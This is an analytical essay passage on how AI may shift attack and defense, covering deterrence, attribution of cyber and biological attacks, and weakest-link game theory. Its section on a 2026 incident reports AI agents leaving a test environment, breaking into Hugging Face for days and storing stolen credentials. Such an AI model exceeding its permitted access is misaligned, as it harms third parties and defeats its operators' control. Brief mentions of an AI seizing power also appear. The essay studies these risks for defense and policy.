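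This is a convincing account of which firms are most exposed, but it does not show how many more attacks to expect. The number depends on which costs AI reduces. If breaking in costs a criminal $1,000 and turning the break-in into money costs $9,000, making break-ins free lowers the total cost by only 10 percent. Murphy and Stone concentrate on the break-in, so Herley's point about money mules is the best reply to them.

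Carlini and colleagues offer some evidence that the second cost will fall too. They had models search half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron, as a blackmailer might search a stolen mailbox. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool found, with fewer false alarms. They also found an executive's affair with a colleague. The search cost between $60 and $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Much cheaper models have appeared since, as AISI's hacking tests showed, but a cheap run in a simulated network does not show that a criminal could make money from such an attack.

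Murphy and Stone's argument mostly concerns ordinary crime, where the losses are painful but companies recover. It becomes relevant to catastrophe when a trailing-edge organization runs something that many people depend on. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 later said they had not meant to cause fuel shortages. Profit-seeking attackers can therefore do far more damage than they need to make money.

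### Has the balance ever changed?

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that easier attacks will change much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he uses three kinds of data to argue that technology has transformed conflict many times without giving either side a lasting advantage.

Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the world, and nobody has eliminated them either. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year between 1980 and 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. Deaths in war per person varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no visible rise in biological attacks.

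Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a tool that favors attack does not favor one party for long.

Most of Cullen O'Keefe's objections in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) are to the graph of war deaths. He is right about the most basic one, that deaths do not measure the balance. The balance compares the costs of attack and defense for a particular pair of opponents, while the number of deaths also depends on how many wars people start and how long they last. A strong defense can even increase deaths by prolonging a war, as in the First World War.

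O'Keefe also agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the graph looks stable partly because it has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 2 to 20 deaths per 100,000 people is the same as from 20 to 200. With today's population of about eight billion, the first step means about 1.4 million more deaths a year and the second about 14 million. This objection is only partly right, because a logarithmic scale makes the swings look smaller but would still show a long-run trend. O'Keefe grants that the lack of a trend is interesting.

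He adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. By his reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several in each century since have. Tabarrok's claim that later wars stayed roughly within the range of 1400 to 1650 therefore depends on including the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648. A commenter on O'Keefe's post suggested instead that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the British population but hardly affected the world total. This is O'Keefe's weakest objection, because the rising peaks could reflect larger alliances as much as deadlier weapons.

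O'Keefe's most useful objection for the weakest-link argument is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many societies have disappeared because an enemy was much stronger for a few years, even though the balance later recovered, and a six-century average can't rule out such short periods. O'Keefe is thinking of an AI system that seizes power, but the same is true of a pandemic that spreads before anyone has a vaccine.

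He also doubts that an AI system would have to defend itself against its own weapons. An AI that did not need breathable air, for example, could poison the atmosphere at little risk to itself. Tabarrok's explanation for stability also doesn't cover a bioterrorist who expects to die in the attack, since that person has no territory to hold and may not care about protection from the disease.

None of these objections applies to the genome data, which is Tabarrok's best evidence. Biological tools became much cheaper and attackers did not appear. But reading DNA is only one step toward a weapon, and probably not the hardest, so cheaper sequencing may have left the chance of success almost unchanged. The data are good evidence against the idea that someone who wants to kill will quickly take up any cheap new tool, but weaker evidence about a tool that helps with every step.

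### Attackers who do not want money

Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame. This matters because, as Herley explains in a later paper, if the gain from an attack is unlimited or the attack costs nothing, the profit condition no longer restrains anyone and defenders must again block every possible attack.

People who want to kill as many strangers as possible come close to this case. They do not have to turn access into money, which is often the hardest step for a thief, or find an attack that is profitable on average over thousands of attempts, since one success may be enough. They also find targets more easily. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who work on one victim at a time need value that is visible and concentrated in a few places. A crowd meets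 both conditions, and if one crowd is guarded, the attackers can look for another.

Attackers who want to kill people rather than make money still have limited budgets. A thief attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost, while these attackers need only enough money, time and skill. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 and earns nothing. No thief will attempt it at any price, but a group that wants the deaths will attempt it if it has $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, many more groups could afford it. Cheaper attacks therefore matter for both kinds of attacker, but the economic reasons for calm apply only to thieves.

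The main protection against the other kind of attacker is that there are few of them. One example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom calls the most extreme of these attackers the "apocalyptic residual". There is no reliable count of attackers of this kind, and we can't infer one from the lack of catastrophic attacks so far, because it could mean that few people want to carry out such an attack or that few are able to.

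Attacks that need no skill are more informative. Almost any adult could drive a car into a crowd, so the rarity of such attacks is good evidence that few people want to kill strangers. It is weaker evidence that few people want to kill millions, because someone with that ambition might skip car attacks and wait for a deadlier weapon.

Rarity also protects people less against a catastrophic attack than against theft. If there are a thousand users for every thief, most users never meet one, but a single attacker with a contagious disease can reach everybody, so the risk depends on the absolute number of attackers rather than the ratio. Suppose again that a million people have the capability and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. To keep the yearly risk below 1 percent, they could make no more than about one attempt per decade between them. A rate that low would be very hard to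 confirm by observation, because even at twice that rate, about one decade in seven would pass without an attempt.

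## Deterrence and attribution

Some people who want to carry out an attack, and could, hold back because they fear the consequences. Strategists often write the attacker's decision as an inequality. The attacker goes ahead if:

pV − c − qL > 0

As before, p is the chance that the attack succeeds. V is what the attacker gains from a success, c is the cost of trying, q is the chance that somebody identifies and punishes the attacker, and L is what the attacker then loses. For a thief, V, c and L can be sums of money. For a government or an extremist group, they stand for whatever it values, and outsiders can only guess at them.

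An attack is worth trying only while pV − c − qL is above zero, so q has to exceed (pV − c) / L to deter it. If pV = 10, c = 1 and L = 100, that threshold is 9 percent. The police don't need to catch most attackers here, because the punishment is so much larger than the expected gain. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Situation | pV | c | L | q needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
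| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| Attempts become ten times cheaper | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.9% |
| The chance of success doubles | 20 | 1 | 100 | 19% |
| The punishment is half as severe | 10 | 1 | 50 | 18% |
| Better defenses halve the chance of success | 5 | 1 | 100 | 4% |
| The attacker values success 20 times as much | 200 | 1 | 100 | no q is enough |

Deterrence by punishment works through q and L. Deterrence by denial lowers p or raises c, making an attack less likely to succeed or more expensive to try. The two support each other, since a defense that halves p also lowers the q that police need to deter an attack.

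AI can change every term. It raises p for unskilled attackers and lowers c for everyone, though lowering c matters little in this example because it was already small. AI can also raise V, as when Carlini and colleagues' models found blackmail material in a stolen mailbox. An attacker who hands the work to an AI agent can claim that the agent acted on its own, and if courts accept that excuse, L falls.

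AI could raise or lower q. Police often learn of a plot from an accomplice, and an attacker with a capable model needs fewer accomplices. But investigators can use AI to read evidence faster, and they can ask the developer of a closed model for its records. No such records exist for an open model run in private.

The probability q is the product of the chance of identifying the attacker and the chance of punishing an attacker once identified. If the first is 90 percent and the second is 5 percent, q is only 4.5 percent, and the attack in the example goes ahead. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of q, so a government that keeps its tracing methods secret to protect them gives up some deterrence.

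### How investigators trace a cyberattack

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to act on it. It usually starts with technical traces. Hackers reuse code, rent servers and keep regular working hours, and an analyst who has studied an earlier break-in may recognize these habits. An attacker can fake any one of these traces, but faking all of them for months is harder.

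Intelligence agencies add to the technical evidence by using informants, intercepting messages and breaking into the attackers' own computers. Repussard argues in *There Is No Attribution Problem, Only a Diplomatic One* that combining technical evidence, intelligence and diplomatic knowledge has allowed governments to name attackers with high confidence. Motive is also evidence, because a state that hacks another to force a concession has to reveal what it wants. This narrows the list of suspects and shows the victim what to threaten in return.

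Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether an accusation is worth the trouble. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either can or cannot solve, and argue that the result depends partly on the political stakes. A government will assign more analysts and risk more secret sources to investigate an attack that shuts hospitals than to investigate a defaced website.

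Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) uses a formal model to argue that attribution gets easier as attacks get larger. An ambitious attack takes longer to prepare and needs deeper access, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake. The victim also has more reason to pay for an investigation and to retaliate. Lindsay uses the model to explain why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones. On this view, many unpunished minor hacks are poor evidence that a state could black out a rival's cities without being punished.

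Lindsay's argument is persuasive for states, but it assumes that more harmful attacks leave more evidence. Victims investigate harder when the harm is greater, but the evidence an attacker leaves depends on how many people, tools and months the operation takes. In most past cyberattacks, large harm required a large operation. AI weakens that connection if it lets one person do the work of a team, and the connection may never have held for biological attacks, since a contagious germ multiplies by itself. In such cases investigators would be highly motivated but have little evidence. Large attacks may also have been rare for other reasons, including that few groups could carry one out.

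Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that identifying the attacker is not enough for deterrence, and that slow, demanding analysis discourages states from relying on punishment. An intrusion meant for spying can look much like one meant for sabotage until something breaks, so a government could know exactly who is inside its power grid and still not know how strongly to respond.

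Attribution errors also weaken deterrence. If a victim tends to blame its usual enemy, a third country can attack with less fear of retaliation, and the enemy gains less from behaving well because it may be blamed anyway.

### Indictments and sanctions

Governments that name a hacker rarely respond with a cyberattack. Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that a country can answer a hack by other means, just as it can answer a land attack with its navy. The United States has relied heavily on criminal charges and financial sanctions. War on the Rocks' *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (2015) describes the turn toward deterrence that year, when the Pentagon called for a "comprehensive cyber deterrence strategy" and President Obama gave the Treasury the power to sanction people who launch cyberattacks on the country.

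China is the most encouraging case of deterrence. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and in September 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen since the middle of 2014. But China was also reorganizing its military in those years, which may explain part of the fall. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The threat of punishment probably reduced break-ins for a while, but the size of the effect is unknown.

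Deterrence has a worse record elsewhere. The United States sanctioned North Korea in January 2015 over the hack of Sony Pictures, and later blamed it for the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world. American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 and six more in 2020, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. A commentary in Small Wars Journal cites the Sony hack and the theft of records from the US government's personnel office as signs that the United States could deter most conventional attacks on its territory but not these hacks.

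In these cases investigators identified the hackers, and the weak factor in the inequality is punishment. An officer whose own government ordered the hack loses little more than some foreign travel, and better tracing cannot change that.

Sanctions may do more by reducing V. After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, American victims risked breaking the law if they paid it a ransom. Researchers at the security company Mandiant later linked the group to ransomware sold under other names. This suggests that the sanctions hurt the group, and that criminals can get around them by using ransomware with a different name.

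Nobody records the attacks that a government considered but was deterred from carrying out. Lists of hacks that followed an indictment therefore make deterrence look less effective than it is, while a year with few attacks makes it look more effective if the attackers had no plans anyway.

### Tracing a biological attack

Before investigators can attribute a biological attack, they may have to recognize that the outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials at first blamed food handlers. The contamination was found to be deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

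The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously an attack, but finding a suspect took years. Investigators relied on microbial forensics, the use of laboratory science to trace a germ to its source. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which research laboratories had shared with one another. Scientists noticed that some of the spores grew into unusual colonies and identified mutations that caused them. They then searched for the same mutations in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the strain. The matches led to a flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

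Many people could have taken spores from the flask, so tracing the spores to it did not identify who sent the letters. Officials had already drawn public attention to the wrong man, the scientist Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government settled with him for about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who looked after the flask, had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and the government closed the case in 2010. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

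Engineered DNA may be easier to trace, because its designer's many choices form a kind of signature. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge*, report on a competition to identify the source laboratory from that signature using machine learning. The organizers took 81,833 plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes, from Addgene, a repository to which laboratories send their designs. Almost 300 teams trained programs on plasmids from known laboratories, then ranked the likely sources of plasmids whose origin the organizers had hidden.

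The best team's first guess was right 81.9 percent of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right laboratory 94.9 percent of the time. The best earlier machine-learning method had scored 70 and 85 percent on the same two measures. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) describes another method, which put the right laboratory in its top ten 90 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time with only a tenth of the sequences. The 76 percent figure may matter more for forensics, since a suspect may have published very little.

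The programs' first guess is wrong almost one time in five, which is too often to justify retaliation, but they are more useful for ruling out suspects. Crook and colleagues combined the winning programs and found that a list of 177 of the 1,314 categories was long enough to include the true laboratory 99 percent of the time. Investigators could therefore set aside about 87 percent of the candidates at a small risk of dropping the culprit. They could not rely on the probabilities that three of the four winning programs gave for their guesses, which differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

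These scores come from an easy version of the problem, as Crook and colleagues acknowledge. The laboratories had put their names on their work and had no reason to disguise it. The organizers also pooled every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, so the programs could at best label a newcomer "unknown". A careful attacker might copy another laboratory's style or use a design tool shared by thousands of others. Someone who spreads a natural germ leaves no design for the programs to analyze. The anthrax in the letters was not genetically engineered, so these programs would not have helped the FBI.

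Attribution is slowest and least certain for biological attacks, where the weakest-link argument is most worrying. Better forensics would still be worth having, because even a 10 percent chance of being identified might worry an attacker who fears a long prison sentence. But a government could not count on finding the culprit in time to prevent a second attack.

### Who can be deterred

States are the easiest attackers to deter by punishment because they have territory, trade and leaders who want to stay in power, and a victim with strong evidence knows where to direct its response. But states also have the most advanced hackers and networks built for deniability, and they vary in how much they care about diplomatic pressure, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. In practice, deterrence between states seems to work poorly against spying and petty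 sabotage and best against attacks that would justify war, which include catastrophic ones.

Criminals have plenty to lose if the police reach them, but Lohn observes that they often live in countries that protect them from foreign victims, and that the host government may direct or influence them, which blurs the line between crime and state action. The host government can then be a better target for pressure, because it can arrest people whom foreign police cannot reach. Criminals are also deterred by anything that makes the money harder to collect, because their motive is still profit.

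Terrorist groups often do not fear being identified. The IRA wanted credit for the Brighton bombing, though its individual members still had reason to hide, and in 1986 a court convicted the man who planted the bomb. The threat of retaliation may make a group more careful if it has territory, businesses or public support to lose. A small cell with none of these has far less to lose. Lohn describes terrorists who use cyberattacks as historically low in technical skill, which has provided some protection, but AI could erode it.

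People who expect to die in the attack have an L close to zero. The inequality then reduces to pV > c, which has no term for police work or forensics. Some of them may still care about their families or how they will be remembered, so L is not always exactly zero. They also care about p, because they may be unwilling to die in an attack that fails. Threats of punishment can also deter helpers such as suppliers and paymasters, who usually intend to live. AI weakens this protection if it replaces those helpers.

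In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, also propose different approaches for states and terrorists. For states, they rely on deterrence. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, first covertly and at the extreme by bombing its data centers, and they expect this threat to hold each side back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". For terrorists, they rely on denying access by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into publicly available models.

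It makes sense to deter states with the threat of sabotage and to deny terrorists access to dangerous capabilities, but both strategies depend on conditions that may not hold. A state can threaten sabotage only if it can see what its rival is building. Denying terrorists access assumes that companies and governments can keep dangerous capabilities secure, but open-weight models have recently matched the hacking skills of the best closed models within months. Chip controls are more promising for limiting the training of the largest models than for limiting the use of small models that are already published. Denying access therefore mostly delays attackers while other defenses are developed.

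### AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent has no freedom or money to lose, so punishment can influence only the people responsible for the agent. Investigators therefore have to find out whose agent it is, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
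| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to one of its own tests |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Some accounts start earlier. The timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) begins on July 9. An agent first tried to leave OpenAI's test environment that day, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

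Hugging Face worked out how it had been attacked long before it knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. They recognized the attacker as an autonomous agent system and reported the attack to the police, but they could not tell which model was behind it, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one.

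The match on July 20 required evidence from both companies. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI explains that its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The server name was a strong clue but not proof of who was responsible, since attackers often route their work through other people's machines, as these agents had done with an application that belonged to another company's customer.

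In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, by which time the victim had called the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because the internal alert came six days after the attack ended. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

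The source of the attack was identified a week after it ended, which is quick, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The company running the agents kept logs, had a monitoring tool and was willing to tell the victim. If a criminal had run an open model on rented computers, Hugging Face would have had the same 17,000 events but no logs from the operator to compare them with. Attribution of AI attacks may therefore depend heavily on the cooperation of whoever ran the model.

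Identification did expose the owner to punishment. California sued OpenAI on November 16 (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

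The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), so L depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Eighty violations would bring a penalty of $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted as a violation, the penalty would be $44 million.

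Because OpenAI did not decide to attack anyone, the threat of such penalties acts on its earlier decision about how much to spend on containing a risky test. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new controls slow its research, so without outside pressure it has some reason to spend too little. But heavy penalties can also lower q, because a company that expects to be sued after disclosing an incident has a reason to conceal the next one, unless the penalty for concealment is worse. Smalley reports that California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators the full list of incidents, so the case may test how penalties affect both containment and disclosure.

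None of this helps with an agent that has no clear owner. Somebody might run one through stolen accounts, lose track of a copy that keeps working on hacked computers, or go bankrupt and leave it running. A court would then have nobody to fine, and the defender could only make the attack fail. Hugging Face had done much of that by July 16, four days before it learned whose agents had attacked it. It had closed the flaws the agents came through, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

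## The game theory of defending every target

When threats of punishment don't work, defenders have to make attacks fail and decide where to spend a limited budget. In the formula for repeated attempts, p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, was a fixed number. In practice p depends on what both sides spend, and each side plans with the other in mind. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side would gain if it alone changed its plan.

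In the weakest-link contest, a defender and an attacker each spread money over n targets at the same time, without seeing the other's choices. The defender wins only if every target holds; otherwise the attacker wins.

The outcome depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns the two sides' spending into the attacker's chance of taking a target. Under the lottery rule, an attacker who spends a against a defense of d succeeds with probability a / (a + d), so $1 against $4 gives a 20 percent chance. Under the auction rule, the side that spends more on a target always wins it. The lottery rule suits contests where luck matters a lot, and the auction rule suits those where strength decides the outcome.

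### Why a defender sometimes gives up

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, worked out the equilibrium under the lottery rule. Suppose that keeping every target is worth W to the defender, that one success is worth V to the attacker, and that neither side gets back what it spends. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the formulas and prove that the game has no other equilibrium. As long as W is at least (n − 1) × V, both sides spend something on every target, and the formulas give the defender a net payoff (its chance of winning times W, minus its spending) of:

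(W − (n − 1)V) × (W / (W + V))^(n + 1)

The table shows what happens when the defender has five times as much at stake as the attacker (W = 5V).

| Targets (n) | Chance that the defender keeps them all | Defender's net payoff, as a share of W | Chance that the defender gives up without spending anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 46% | 0% |
| 4 | 48% | 16% | 0% |
| 6 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
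| 11 | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| 21 | 9% | 0% | 75% |

With up to six targets, the defender holds each one with a probability of five in six. Each extra target multiplies the chance of holding them all by five-sixths and gives the defender another target to pay for. At six targets, the defender holds all of them a third of the time, but its spending equals the expected value of doing so.

With more than six targets, the defender protects either all of them or none, because the attacker can take any unprotected target for almost nothing. If the defender always protected them all, the attacker would spend so much that defending would lose money on average. If the defender never protected any, the attacker would hardly need to spend, and a modest defense would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, the defender therefore mixes the two strategies, and with 11 targets it protects them all half the time.

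Clark and Konrad found that a defender with an advantage at each target still ends up with a payoff of zero if there are enough targets. If each dollar of defense does as much as ten dollars of attack, the effect is the same as making W ten times larger, so the defender's payoff reaches zero at 51 targets instead of six. A company with thousands of computers has far more targets than that.

But the threshold also depends on W, which is enormous for a catastrophic attack. If W is 1,000 times V and there are 20 targets, the defender keeps them all about 98 percent of the time and gains far more than it spends. V can be large too, for an extremist who would give up everything for one success, but they can spend only what they have. The conclusion that defending isn't worth the cost is therefore more convincing for a firm protecting its profits than for a government protecting millions of lives.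 For the government, it matters more how much money each side has.

### Why the attacker strikes only one target

Under the lottery rule, the attacker spreads its money over all the targets because the first dollar spent on each one raises the chance of success more than the tenth. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) show that under the auction rule the attacker instead strikes at most one target in every equilibrium, choosing both the target and the amount of force at random. They call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

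The defender also has to be unpredictable, since an attacker who knew the exact level of protection could win by spending slightly more. In one equilibrium, the defender draws a single random amount and puts that amount on every target, so protection is high everywhere or low everywhere. If the amount is $3 million, an attacker who sends $4 million to one target wins. Sending another $2 million to a second target wouldn't help, because $4 million beats any amount that $2 million beats.

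The attacker in this model may also spend nothing. If W is more than nV, the attacker doesn't attack with probability 1 − nV/W. With four targets, that is 20 percent of the time when W = 5V and 96 percent when W = 100V. In the second case, the attacker wins only about 2 percent of the time because it rarely attacks. If W is less than nV, the attacker always attacks, and the defender sometimes leaves every target undefended.

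A strong defense therefore works mostly by making attacks rare. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that this could explain why waves of terrorism are infrequent, which researchers usually attribute to terrorists' lack of resources. If this explanation is right, a decade with few attacks does not show that attackers lack resources or that defenders could safely spend less, because attackers hold back only while the defense remains strong.

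Choosing not to attack makes sense only if the attacker has another use for its resources. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) mentions earlier work on "committed" attackers, who have no other use for their resources and keep attacking until they run out of targets or the defender beats them. People who want to kill as many strangers as possible may be closer to this type, in which case a strong defense would make them fail more often but would not deter them.

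Their own model gives a terrorist group two kinds of attack. Conventional attacks can be any size, while suicide attacks do more damage for the money but can only be scaled up one attacker at a time. The group attacks at most one target. Suicide attacks become more common as the cost of recruiting and training attackers falls. Arce and colleagues note that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also come in large units, but that terrorists had not found them cost-effective because they are hard to obtain and easier for intelligence services to detect. If AI lowered the cost of obtaining such a weapon, the model would predict more frequent use.

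Many real systems have backups, so an attacker has to destroy several targets at once. Kovenock and Roberson count a group of m interchangeable targets, any one of which keeps the group working, as 1/m of a critical target. In their example, a system has six critical targets, which must all work, and two groups of five interchangeable targets. Its 16 targets are only as exposed as 6.4 critical ones. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) found a similar pattern in networks that the attacker wants to cut apart. The attacker strikes one random minimal set of nodes, meaning a set with no more nodes than needed to disconnect the network.

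### Testing the theory with students

Kovenock and colleagues tested both rules on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, one student attacked and another defended four boxes by putting tokens on them. The defender won 200 tokens if all four boxes held, and the attacker won 40 or 80 tokens if at least one fell. Both lost the tokens they spent, whoever won. Half the students played under the lottery rule and half under the auction rule. Everyone played 20 rounds with each of the two attacker prizes, switched roles after ten, and faced a randomly chosen opponent every round. They earned $25 on average.

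| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker's win rate, predicted | Attacker's win rate, observed | Rounds in which the attacker struck at most one box | Rounds in which the defender protected all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 tokens | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 tokens | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 tokens | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 tokens | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% |

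The win rates were close to the predictions. Even with five times as much at stake, defenders under the lottery rule lost about half the time. Many also gave up when the theory predicted they would. Under the auction rule with the larger prize, defenders left every box undefended in 30 percent of rounds, compared with a predicted 37.5 percent.

The biggest surprise was that attackers under the lottery rule struck all four boxes in only 24 percent of rounds with the small prize and 32 percent with the large one, when in theory they should have done so every time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Attackers seem to have earned slightly less as a result. Excluding attackers who spent wildly, those who struck one box for the small prize earned about 3.8 tokens a round, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four. Including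 the wild spenders, the difference almost disappears.

Both sides also overspent. Under the lottery rule, they spent between a fifth and a half more than the theory predicted. When the attacker's prize was 80 tokens, defenders should have broken even but lost about 14 tokens a round.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the all-or-nothing goal roughly as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about real attackers, who don't know exactly what the defender has at stake and usually have far more than four targets to choose from.

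### How much richer the defender has to be

The models so far let both sides spend as much as they think a win is worth. In the General Lotto version of the game, each side has a budget instead, X for the defender and Y for the attacker, and cares only about winning. Spending can vary from one occasion to the next, as long as it matches the budget on average. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, both give the solution under the auction rule. It depends on one number, the attacker's relative strength:

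α = nY / X

The defender keeps every target with probability 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if α is larger. Paarporn and Marden point out that the defender does as well as it would in an ordinary contest against an opponent with n times the attacker's budget.

Suppose the defender has ten times the attacker's budget, Y, and must protect 20 targets. Then α = 20/10 = 2, and the defender keeps them all only 25 percent of the time. The attacker always strikes one target, chosen at random, with a force anywhere between 0 and 2Y. Matching that range at all 20 targets takes 20Y on average, twice the defender's budget, so the defender can do this only half the time, and when it does, it wins half the time.

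| Defender's budget (n = 20) | α | Chance that the defender keeps every target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attacker's | 2 | 25% |
| 20 times | 1 | 50% |
| 100 times | 0.2 | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02 | 99% |

Costs rise steeply toward the bottom of the table. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes ten times as much money, and even 99 percent is poor protection against a catastrophe if attackers try more than once. Costs also rise in proportion to n, so a defender with 200 targets needs ten times the budgets shown. An attacker may be able to raise n by finding a new kind of weakness. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, study a related game in which players can add battlefields before the fighting starts.

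Requiring budgets to hold only on average makes the problem tractable, but it can help the attacker a lot. At α = 1, the attacker sometimes spends little and at other times up to 2Y. If it could never spend more than Y, a defender with 20Y could put Y on each of the 20 targets and never lose, because ties go to the defender in these models. Under the average rule, the same defender has only a 50 percent chance of holding them all. The average rule better fits a terrorist group that can save for years, while a fixed limit better fits an attacker who lacks a skill that money can't buy.

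### What happens when the assumptions change

The Lotto game assumes one attacker, equally exposed targets, total loss from a single breach, no recovery, and a defender who cannot move its money once the attack begins. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time in the example with 20 targets and a defender ten times richer than the attacker. The results follow from the same formulas or from simple arithmetic.

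| Change to the example | Result for the defender |
|---|---|
| None | Keeps every target 25% of the time |
| Ten attackers pool their budgets | Keeps every target 2.5% of the time |
| Defense is ten times as effective at 15 of the 20 targets | Keeps every target 67.5% of the time |
| A breach costs only the target that falls | Keeps 95% of the total value on average |
| The defender can undo nine breaches in ten | Avoids lasting loss 92.5% of the time |
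| The defender sees where the attack is coming and can move its money in time | Keeps every target every time |
| The attacker sees the defenses before choosing | Loses a target every time |

More attackers make defense harder if they pool their money, but some groups may not pool it. Kovenock and Roberson cite a model by Chowdhury and Topolyan in which all the attackers benefit from one success, so each would rather let another pay and only one of them spends anything. This probably doesn't apply to attackers who each want the credit. Attackers who act separately don't raise the cost of defense if strength decides the outcome, since a defense that stops the strongest of them stops the rest. If luck matters, each attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds, as with the thousand burglars.

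Unequal targets can help the defender because those that are easy to protect need less money, which leaves more for the others. In the table's example, the five difficult targets take up about three-quarters of the budget, and the attacker strikes them about three-quarters of the time. Kovenock and Roberson's review of earlier models describes another problem, which arises when only the defender knows which targets are weak. The defender wants to guard those targets most heavily, but if the attacker can see the defenses, it learns where the weak targets are.

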